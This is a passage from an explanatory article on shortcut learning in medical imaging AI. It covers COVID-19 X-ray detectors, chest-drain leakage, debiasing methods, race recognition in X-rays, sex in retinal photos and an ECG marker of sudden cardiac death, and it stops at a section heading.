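An attribution map shows which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, but not what changes to them would alter its prediction. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained one network, G, to make negative X-rays look positive, and another, F, to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish the altered X-rays from real ones, which pushed G and F to produce convincing images. Another term in the loss penalised any difference between an X-ray x and F(G(x)), so that translating it there and back would return the original. This discourages changes unrelated to the difference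 between positive and negative X-rays.

G and F changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed side markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably gave the translated X-rays the new label, so G and F must have changed most of the features the detectors used. However, this result doesn't show how much the detectors relied on the lungs and how much on the markers.

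The researchers also tested some cues by hand. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, only four of 1,000 swaps raised the negative X-ray's score more, and none lowered the positive one's score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised its log odds by 6.57. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the cues can change the network's output, but not how much the cues matter for a typical patient.

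### When the external test shares the shortcut

The external test exposed these detectors because the markers in Spain were different, but the two collections also shared some possible shortcuts. The position of the shoulders differed between positive and negative X-rays in both, so a network that relied on it would keep some of the resulting accuracy on the Spanish X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to identify the patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or back. These networks also worked on the other collection. If one sex had more COVID-19 cases in both collections, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the external test.

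They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. When they tested the networks on outside data, half of the performance disappeared. Their evidence about the remaining half is weaker. They showed that shortcuts were available and that positioning affected the output, but they did not measure how much of the score depended on those shortcuts.

### Contrast and sharpness as cues

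Shortcuts remained in the lung tissue itself even after some researchers cut away everything except the lungs, which removed the markers and borders. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, suspected the picture's contrast and sharpness. Both depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's image processing, and they affect every part of the picture. Developers cannot simply remove contrast, because a network also needs it to detect disease.

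To find out whether a data set contains such a cue, they built networks that could detect nothing else:

1. They took 46,894 X-rays that showed no disease and divided them at random into two equal groups.
2. They changed the contrast of every X-ray in one group, or the sharpness in a separate version.
3. They trained a network to tell the groups apart. With no disease in either group, it could only learn the change they had made.
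4. They ran it on COVID-19 data from one American health system, Henry Ford Health, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months. It should have found no difference, and its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on the cue and the network design.
5. They added the contrast or sharpness change to one class of the same data. The network now separated the classes perfectly.

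They then ran these "detectives" on other collections without further training. On COVIDx, a popular public data set, the sharpness detective separated COVID-19 patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective reached 0.81, although neither had been trained to recognize the disease. On three collections curated by medical professionals, every AUC was between 0.45 and 0.56. One of the three came from Valencia, like the Spanish data that had misled DeGrave and colleagues' networks, but its positives and negatives came from the same group of 11 hospitals.

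Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary COVID-19 detector on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data:

| Training data | AUC on own test data | University of Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who looked only at the first column of scores would have chosen the wrong detector. The lower score of 0.78 is also a more believable estimate of how much a network can learn about COVID-19 from a chest X-ray. The comparison shows that careful data collection can largely prevent the problem. It does not prove that contrast and sharpness caused the collapse, because COVIDx probably contains other differences between its sources, such as markers.

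The same method revealed a difference between real X-rays and synthetic ones from an image generator. The contrast detective's AUC was 0.05, so it separated the two almost perfectly but in reverse order. A developer who adds synthetic X-rays to get more examples of a rare disease could therefore introduce a new shortcut, even if the images look realistic.

### Chest drains

Even data from a single hospital can contain a shortcut if the X-rays show signs of treatment. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which can be fatal. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients who have already been diagnosed and treated, and a network can learn to find the tube. This is a form of label leakage, and hospital records contain similar traces of treatment.

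The errors affect the patients who most need the detector. Someone with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and no drain may still be waiting for a diagnosis, but the absence of a drain makes the network more likely to classify them as healthy. Testing the network on X-rays from other hospitals may not reveal this, because doctors there also use drains. Scoring four groups separately does reveal it: patients with and without a pneumothorax, each with and without a drain. The lowest of the four scores is the *worst-group accuracy*.

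In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues measured the effect with RAD-DINO, a 2025 chest X-ray model that turns each picture into a list of 768 numbers. They left RAD-DINO unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output. In the training set, all 576 patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and all 576 patients without one had no drain. The classifier's worst-group accuracy, the lowest across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, was 33.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training the same classifier on equal numbers of each combination raised this to 56.0%, which is still poor.

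### Removing a shortcut that developers know about

Once developers know the shortcut, they can rebalance the data or change the training. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing this. One task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They selected training X-rays so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. They then tested each network on CheXpert's standard test set and on an inverted one, in which the link between sex and diagnosis was reversed in 95% of cases.

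The simplest remedy, rebalancing, repeats X-rays from the rare combinations until sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. The other methods try to keep sex out of the features that the network uses for the diagnosis, which researchers call *feature disentanglement*. In most of them, the network reduces each X-ray to four numbers. Two of these, z₁, must predict the effusion, and the other two, z₂, must predict sex. The loss is

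L = L_cls + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where L_cls is the usual classification loss, D measures how much the two pairs depend on each other, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The methods differ in how they calculate D. An adversarial method instead trains a second classifier to guess sex from the network's features, and trains the network to make it fail.

| Method | AUC on standard test | AUC on inverted test | Accuracy of guessing sex from the effusion features | Minutes of training |
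|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |

Most remedies did not lower the score on the standard test, and several raised it by 0.09. Only maximum mean discrepancy lowered it, by 0.05. Rebalancing did almost as well as the best methods, although its effusion features still contained a good deal of information about sex. That information made little difference to these scores, but it may matter if the data change again.

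Whether the remedy lowers the score depends on the test, however. The untreated network scored 0.79 on both the standard test and one with no link between sex and diagnosis, so the shortcut helped little on either. On new data with the same 95% link as the training set, a model given only the patient's sex would have an AUC of 0.95, higher than any score in the table. A developer who tests on such data will conclude that the remedy made the model worse.

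Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the link. On the chest X-rays, several remedies already helped when the proportion was between 70% and 85%. For an artificial cue they added to retinal scans, clear gains appeared only at around 90%. They warn that removing one shortcut does not rule out others, and that a network may switch to a different one.

### Correcting a network with few examples

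Their remedies used thousands of training images. Delzer and Bender tried a harder setting, in which developers have very few examples that contradict the shortcut. The closest of their tasks to reading chest X-rays was finding breast cancer in microscope pictures of tissue from two hospitals, where one hospital's pictures are pinker and the other's more purple. In one version, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. In a milder version, the healthy samples came equally from both. Each version had 800 training pictures, with only eight for each rare combination of hospital and diagnosis.

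They first trained an ordinary network and then tried five corrections:

- Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a small set with equal groups.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- RR-ClArC leaves that direction in place but penalises the network for reacting to it.
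- Counterfactual knowledge distillation edits each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the tissue has really changed class. If only the cue has changed, the picture joins the training set with its old label.

| Correction | Strong link: average of groups | Strong link: worst group | Milder link: average of groups | Milder link: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
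| None | 55.3% | 9.2% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 63.2% | 23.0% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 53.9% | 81.0% | 75.6% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 62.6% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 68.7% | 75.1% | 54.9% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 78.7% | 45.9% | 75.4% | 36.2% |

Every correction helped when the link was strong, but the two with the best averages in that case did not improve the average when the link was weaker. Counterfactual distillation was the most consistent across all the tasks, most of which were not medical. However, its teacher was another network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert who can judge thousands of edited pictures.

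The uncorrected network with the strong link scored 99.0% on validation pictures with the same mix as the training set. If RR-ClArC averages 81.3% across the four groups and scores at least 68.7% on each, its overall accuracy on that mix cannot be higher than about 93%. The correction therefore lowers accuracy by more than five points on data where the shortcut still works, and raises it by 26 points on the balanced test.

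All the corrections except counterfactual distillation require information about which pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to get this information automatically by grouping similar attribution maps, but the groups were too poor to use when the link between colour and cancer was strong. Choosing the settings was also unreliable because the validation set had only two pictures in each rare group, so a single picture could shift a group's score by 50 points.

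### Using an AI agent to find the suspect features

Fel and colleagues tried to reduce the need for people to name the shortcut. They returned to the chest-drain problem and trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites RAD-DINO's output as a combination of a few features from a list of 12,288. They kept the 120 features that best separated patients with and without a pneumothorax. For each feature, they showed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 five X-rays with the relevant areas highlighted and asked it for a score from 0 to 10.

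They used two versions of the request. In the first, they explained that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and asked whether the feature marked a tube. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked only whether the feature marked something that was not itself evidence of a pneumothorax. The first version gave 24 suspect features and the second gave 38, with 18 appearing in both. With the second, they also found features that marked heart-monitoring wires, text printed on the film and the edges of the image.

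The researchers then used the suspect features to sort X-rays by how strongly they contained the cue. The average difference between X-rays with a strong cue and those with a weak one gave a direction v in RAD-DINO's 768 numbers. If the linear classifier has weights w on these numbers, moving an X-ray's numbers a distance δ along v changes the classifier's score by δ(w · v). Penalising the square of this change pushes w · v towards zero, so the classifier ignores the drain even though RAD-DINO's output still contains it.

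With up to eight such directions, the agents' features raised worst-group accuracy to the level of training on balanced data, and in several cases above it. But the method depended on more information about drains than the second request suggests. That request listed medical devices among its examples of suspect cues. The researchers also sorted X-rays from a set they had balanced using drain labels, and they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires the same labels. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's score by four points. Worst-group accuracy also doesn't show whether the method became less accurate for ordinary patients, most of whom may belong to groups where the drain is a good guide.

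The worst fault of the 2020 COVID-19 detectors came from a way of collecting data that developers can avoid. The RAD-DINO result shows that a classifier built on a recent chest X-ray model can still rely on the presence of a drain if drains and disease are linked in its training data. Fel and colleagues made that link perfect on purpose, so their experiment does not show how often models in hospitals do the same. Larger datasets may not solve the problem. Müller and Berens point out that merging data from many hospitals can create new links between hospital and disease, however many X-rays there are.

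## Patient race and sex read from medical images

A network that can recognise the hospital from an X-ray can also recognise things about the patient that doctors do not see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. They define race as a social, political and legal construct, distinct from genetic ancestry. The chest X-rays came from about 209,000 patients in three collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The study covered Asian, Black and White patients. It left out Hispanic patients, whom the collections recorded differently, and groups too small to analyse.

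The AUCs below are for recognising Black patients.

| Image | AUC on the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |

Radiologists know of no sign of race in these images. Gichoya and colleagues describe a widely held but tacit belief among radiologists that identifying race from the images is almost impossible. A 2025 study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists and found significantly more demographic information in the model. But nobody trains radiologists to look for race, so their failure doesn't prove that people can't see the signal.

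### Explanations that failed

Racial groups differ on average in body size, bone and breast density, and rates of certain diseases. Gichoya and colleagues asked how well each of these factors predicts race without the image.

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

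None of these performs nearly as well as the chest X-ray networks. But a network might detect much more about a patient's build than body-mass index captures, so the researchers also tested the networks within groups of similar body-mass index, where the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. Among patients with no disease on the X-ray, it was between 0.91 and 0.95. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which are mostly bone, left the AUC at about 0.95, although some bone may have remained.

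A network trained on data with an equal distribution of disease had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing the data may have left too few X-rays to learn from, or disease may help more than the other tests suggest.

The researchers then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patches of light and dark and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks could still recognise race after strong filtering of either kind. Some high-pass images looked so empty that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, while blurring them lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Even with images of 4 × 4 pixels, the networks did better than guessing.

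The researchers also could not trace the signal to any one part of the image. In most cases, a model could predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. They concluded that developers may be unable to make a model "colorblind" by deleting racial information from its images.

### How the X-ray was taken

Gichoya and colleagues considered it unlikely that their results came from hospitals imaging patients of different races differently. Networks still recognised race when all the images came from one machine or one hospital, and in two of the chest X-ray collections every patient had gone through the same process, "presumably independently of race".

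That presumption is doubtful. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical choices in taking and processing X-rays affect a network's predictions of race. One such choice is the view. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, while those too ill to stand are often X-rayed from the front in bed. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe such parameters as major contributors to the recognition of race. They also cite a study by Burns and colleagues in which the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their positions, was enough to identify race.

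Lotter linked this to *underdiagnosis*, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely calling a patient healthy. Earlier work had found that underdiagnosis was more common for Black patients. Lotter reduced this bias by recalibrating a model to compensate for the technical differences, without using patients' demographics.

A made-up example shows how that is possible. Suppose a detector finds 80% of sick patients imaged in one view and 60% of those imaged in another, because its scores run lower in the second. Three quarters of the sick patients in group A get the first view, but only one quarter in group B do. The detector then finds 75% of the sick patients in group A and 65% in group B. If developers set a separate threshold for each view, so that the detector finds 70% in both, the gap closes even though the model is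 never given anyone's group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) also traces such differences to the decision threshold that all groups share.

Research on heart ultrasound also supports this explanation. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos, and these predictions generalized to other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. The researchers attribute the race predictions to known confounders.

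Race predictions from chest X-rays carried over between hospitals, which is evidence that they don't depend on a quirk of any single hospital. It is weaker evidence that they don't depend on habits hospitals share. Such habits can create the same difference in separate collections, as with shoulder position in both COVID-19 collections. It is still unknown how much of the signal would remain if every patient were X-rayed in the same way.

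### Sex from photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists knew of no sign of a patient's sex in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network to identify sex using almost 1.8 million images and reached an AUC of 0.97, according to a comparison in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Nobody had replicated this result by 2020, according to Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*.

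*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.93 using 84,743 photographs. The network's accuracy was 86.5% on its own collection and 78.6% on 252 photographs from another clinic. Most of the drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. Accuracy was 69.4% for these eyes and 85.4% for healthy ones, which suggests that the network relied on the eye itself and not only on the camera.

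Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn such a signal into something people could use. They treated pictures of the network's workings as a source of guesses, which they then had to test:

1. They trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. They excluded diseased eyes so that the network could not use differences in disease between men and women. Its AUC was 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from the other, a Vancouver hospital.
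2. They studied heat maps of where the network was sensitive, and photographs altered to look more male or more female to it. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From this they wrote down 14 measurable differences to look for.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and found nine.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, with a correction for making several tests. Five held up.

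In men, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper quarter on the temple side. The ring around the optic disc was also darker. The first 100 photographs suggested that men had larger optic discs, but the second test did not confirm this.

They then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each test, participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one male eye and one female eye, and picked the male one. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither reliably better than guessing. Training took about 15 minutes and included a short presentation, then 50 practice pairs with feedback. The ophthalmologists already averaged 74.3% during practice.

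In the test after training, again without feedback, the ophthalmologists' accuracy was higher by an effect size of 2.63, meaning 2.63 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is the 6.5 points by which their scores varied before training, they gained about 17 points, reaching roughly 69%. The share of correct choices between a male and a female eye is equivalent to an AUC, so at 69% the trained ophthalmologists would have come fairly close to this network's 0.73, but not to Poplin and colleagues' 0.97.

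Participants in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments stayed at chance even when told which coloured patch to look for, but looking for a denser web of vessels probably takes less working memory. Everyone in the retinal study got both the presentation and the practice, so some of the gain may have come from feedback rather than the five signs. The photographs used to confirm the signs also came from the same Vancouver hospital as those used to find them. And even if male and female eyes do differ in these signs, the network may not have used them. Still, the study shows that people can learn to read at least part of a signal they couldn't read before, as also happened with a marker of sudden cardiac death in electrocardiograms.

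### Recovering an attribute and using it

Researchers say that a diagnostic network *encodes* an attribute such as sex if another model can recover it from the network's internal features. To measure this, they freeze the trained network and fit a simple classifier to its last layer of features. High accuracy shows that the features contain the information, but not that the diagnosis depends on it.

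Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, z₁ for the amount of fluid around the lungs and z₂ for the patient's sex, and computes its score for fluid as

s = z₁ + w · z₂

If w is 0, anyone can read the patient's sex from z₂, but changing z₂ doesn't change the diagnosis. If w is 0.5, a man and a woman with the same amount of fluid get different scores, so the network would miss more cases in one sex than in the other with a single threshold.

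Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to recognise race, and took the evidence of unequal diagnosis from earlier studies. Their experiments therefore don't establish their conclusion that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". Sutariya and Petersen describe evidence against this conclusion from Glocker and colleagues. Networks trained for a single diagnosis encoded race about as much as a network trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs, which had never learned to diagnose anything and so could not have picked up race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues also found that the underdiagnosis of Black patients tended to disappear once they accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

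A better test is to train many versions of a model that encode the attribute to different degrees, and check whether errors become more unequal between groups as the encoding gets stronger. If they don't, the model probably encodes the attribute without using it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research on "shortcut testing" found that medical models often encode age or sex, but that this does not always lead to unfair predictions.

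### Fairness at the training hospital and elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR. The models covered three diseases and the label "no finding", with several training methods and settings. For each disease, they measured the difference between two groups in the share of patients with the disease whom the model missed. For "no finding", they measured the difference in how often the model called ill patients healthy. They compared White with Black patients, men with women, White men with Black women, and people aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 to 100. The largest gaps, up to 30 percentage points, were between the age groups.

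Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. This pattern would be expected if the models were using demographic shortcuts. But the versions also differed in other ways. A training setting that changes how strongly a model encodes age may also change what it learns about disease.

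Correcting the models worked well at the training site. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 points between the youngest and oldest patients. Group DRO and DANN, an adversarial method for removing the attribute from the network's features, both closed this gap with little change in AUC. But fairer models for "no finding" had a larger gap in *calibration*, so a given risk score was less likely to correspond to the same actual risk in both groups. They also did worse on two measures of accuracy.

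Much of the fairness was lost at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five more collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC on the original data usually had a higher AUC on the new data, but fairness was much less predictable. For age and fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the fairness gap on the original data and the gap on the new data was 0.98. For collapsed lung in White men and Black women, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had only a weak positive one.

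They explain the change with a simple sum:

gap at new site = gap at training site + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

One model trained on CheXpert misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose for both sexes, by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points after rounding. Correcting the model for a sex gap on CheXpert could not have helped because there was almost no gap there.

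A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing the new hospital's data. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing, over 42 combinations of hospital, attribute and diagnosis. Models whose features revealed the least about the attribute stayed fairer on average than models chosen for having the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN did best.

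This supports removing demographic information even though encoding it is harmless by itself. The evidence for race is limited. Only one of the five outside collections, CheXpert, records race, so only eight of the 42 combinations include it, all from one hospital system. The tiny p-values in the comparison also appear to come from resampling the same 42 results, which makes them weak evidence about hospitals outside the study.

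Removing an attribute can also be a mistake. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer. Sex is a direct cause of risk, so a model should use it to the right extent. They also warn that forcing error rates to be equal across groups can make a model worse for everyone.

Regulation does not ensure that anyone will notice a new gap. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test a clinical model on outside data. The agency had approved 882 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024). In the same article, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead researchers, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough.

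The problem persists in newer, more general models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model that can be used to look for many diseases, including ones not in its training data. On five public data sets, the model underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were consistently larger than those of the radiologists.

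### Locating cues that people cannot see

Heat maps help little when a person sees nothing unusual in the highlighted area. Achara and colleagues therefore compare maps statistically rather than by eye. Their method, OSCAR, uses three networks. T is the diagnostic network under suspicion. B learns the same diagnosis from data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes. S learns to predict sex.

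For each test image, the method divides the three heat maps into the same regions and ranks the regions by importance. The median rank of each region over all images gives one profile per network. If T relies on sex, its profile should resemble that of S more than the diagnosis itself requires. One way to measure this is a partial correlation, which in its standard form is

r(T,S | B) = [r(T,S) − r(T,B) · r(S,B)] / √[(1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(S,B)²)]

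Suppose T's profile has a correlation of 0.7 with B's, and S's has a correlation of 0.5 with B's, perhaps because the lungs matter to all three networks. This overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.35 between T and S, so if their correlation is 0.35, the partial correlation is 0. If their correlation is 0.6, the partial correlation is about 0.40, which suggests a shortcut. The method then maps the regions that contributed most.

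Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs, and brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The correlations rose as the researchers strengthened the link between the attribute and the label in the training data, and could be used to distinguish a localized cue from one spread across the image. Weakening the regions that OSCAR identified reduced the disparities in worst-group performance. The evidence is still correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Two networks can rely on the same part of the lung for different reasons, and a doctor can't tell from a region on a map what to look for there.

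*RadDiff* (2026) attempts that last step by describing in words how two sets of medical images differ. Its developers applied it to X-rays that a classifier had assigned to White or Asian patients with more than 95% confidence, and concluded that non-biological confounders largely drive the recognition of race. But the classifier may not use every difference between the two sets, so each description still needs a test like those Delavari and colleagues ran on their 14 guesses.

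Developers can also try to weaken a cue without locating it. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that training on randomly altered images makes diagnostic models fairer and reduces their ability to detect race. Sutariya and Petersen tried three ways of preparing the X-rays instead. Masking blacks out everything outside the lungs and a margin around them, cropping cuts the picture to a rectangle around the lungs, and local equalisation evens out the contrast. They trained diagnostic networks on MIMIC-CXR, measured how well a classifier could recover race from the frozen features, and repeated the measurements on CheXpert:

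| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Local equalisation | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Even when the images were not cropped, masked or equalised, race was much harder to recover from these diagnostic networks than from X-rays using a network trained to identify it. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which reduced both the encoding of race and the difference between groups while barely worsening diagnosis, although it reduced neither on MIMIC-CXR itself. Masking removed the most racial information but did not narrow the difference, and equalisation narrowed it slightly but left the encoding unchanged.

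## A sign of sudden cardiac death found in electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity as a line that rises and falls with each beat. Ten electrodes on the patient's chest and limbs pick up this activity, and the machine combines their readings into twelve traces called *leads*, which show the same beats from different angles. The tall spike in each beat, called the QRS complex, comes from the signal that makes the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, contract. The letters stand for a small dip (Q), a sharp peak (R) and a second dip (S).

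In a cardiac arrest, the signals that coordinate the heartbeat fail. Often the ventricles beat far too fast (ventricular tachycardia) or quiver without pumping (ventricular fibrillation). In a heart attack, by contrast, a blockage cuts off the blood supply to part of the heart. More than 300,000 Americans die of sudden cardiac arrest each year, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover a Hidden Electrical Signal in the Heart*. An implanted defibrillator can detect a dangerous rhythm and stop it with a shock, but doctors have to know in advance who needs one.

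Doctors mostly decide who gets an implanted defibrillator by using ultrasound to measure the *ejection fraction*, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. A value of 35% or less counts as severely reduced. About two thirds of the defibrillators implanted in high-risk patients never have to fire. Choosing patients this way also misses most of the people who die suddenly. Obermeyer and colleagues (2026) found in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death* that only 21.7% of sudden deaths in their Swedish records followed a reduced reading. The other patients had a better reading or had never had the ultrasound.

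### Learning from death certificates

Obermeyer's team wanted to know whether an ordinary ECG could give better warning of sudden cardiac death. They collected 441,614 ECGs from one Swedish region and linked them to death certificates and health records. *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk* (Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model trained on 1,827 ECGs of people in Portland, Oregon, who later died suddenly. Its control patients came from separate samples. Collecting cases and controls separately is risky, as the COVID-19 detectors showed. In the Swedish data, both came from the same health system.

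The label was whether the patient had a sudden cardiac death within a year of the ECG. The death certificates stopped at the end of 2016, so they did not cover a full year after every 2016 ECG. The team therefore searched the health records for a later visit showing that the patient had survived the year, and left the ECG out of the results if they found none.

The network was a 64-layer ResNet, which Obermeyer calls "a workhorse model everyone uses" in Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. The researchers trained it to predict sudden death over periods from six months to two years. They combined these predictions with predictions of the ejection fraction and of death from other causes.

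Researchers who check the same test set again and again will tend to keep whatever choices happen to suit it. Obermeyer's team guarded against this by splitting the patients into three groups, keeping all of a patient's ECGs together:

1. They trained the network on 30% of the data.
2. They used another 30% to test it and to produce every result they first sent to the journal *Nature*.
3. They left the remaining 40% untouched. They told the editors that, if the paper moved forward, they would retrain the model on the first 60% by the same method, freeze it and reproduce the main results on the rest.

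Obermeyer acknowledged to the editors that this might go badly and that they might then change their minds about the paper. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the published results, which can be set beside those the referees first saw:

| Test data | What the model had to predict | AUC before retraining | AUC in the published article |
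|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sudden cardiac death | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| United States | Ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| Taiwan | Arrest caused by an arrhythmia | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The locked Swedish data contained 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80. If the team had overfitted the first test set, the model's score should have dropped on these patients, although training on twice as much data could have hidden a small drop. Because the locked data came from the same region and years as the rest, only the foreign data could show whether the model relied on a quirk of the whole Swedish collection.

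### Who was at high risk

The team based its threshold for high risk on past trials of defibrillators. In the groups that did not receive one, the median rate of sudden death was 4.9% a year, so the team set the threshold such that patients above it would be at least that likely to die suddenly.

In the published results, 2.2% of the sample was above the network's threshold, and 7.0% of this group died suddenly within a year. Patients with a reduced ejection fraction made up 1.9% of the sample, and 4.6% of them died suddenly. Out of 100,000 ECGs, the network would flag 2,200, including 154 from patients who died suddenly, while a reduced ejection fraction would flag 1,900, including 87 from such patients.

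Ejection fraction had not flagged 86.1% of the network's high-risk group, but most people in the sample had never had the ultrasound that measures it. In the results before retraining, about 53% of the high-risk ECGs came from patients with no ejection fraction on record, 28% from patients with a reading above 35%, and 19% from patients with a reduced one. Part of the network's advantage is therefore that an ECG is cheap enough for nearly everyone to have one. But the published model also found people whom the ultrasound had missed. Among patients with a normal reading, it identified a group with a sudden death rate of 6.4%, higher than the rate for patients with a reduced ejection fraction.

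The two tests work better together. Patients with both a high-risk ECG and a reduced ejection fraction had by far the worst survival, while those with only a reduced ejection fraction did quite well. Each test misses most of the sudden deaths. Before retraining, only 20.4% of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death were in the network's high-risk group, and 18.1% came from patients with a reduced ejection fraction.

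### Did the network learn about heart rhythm or about illness?

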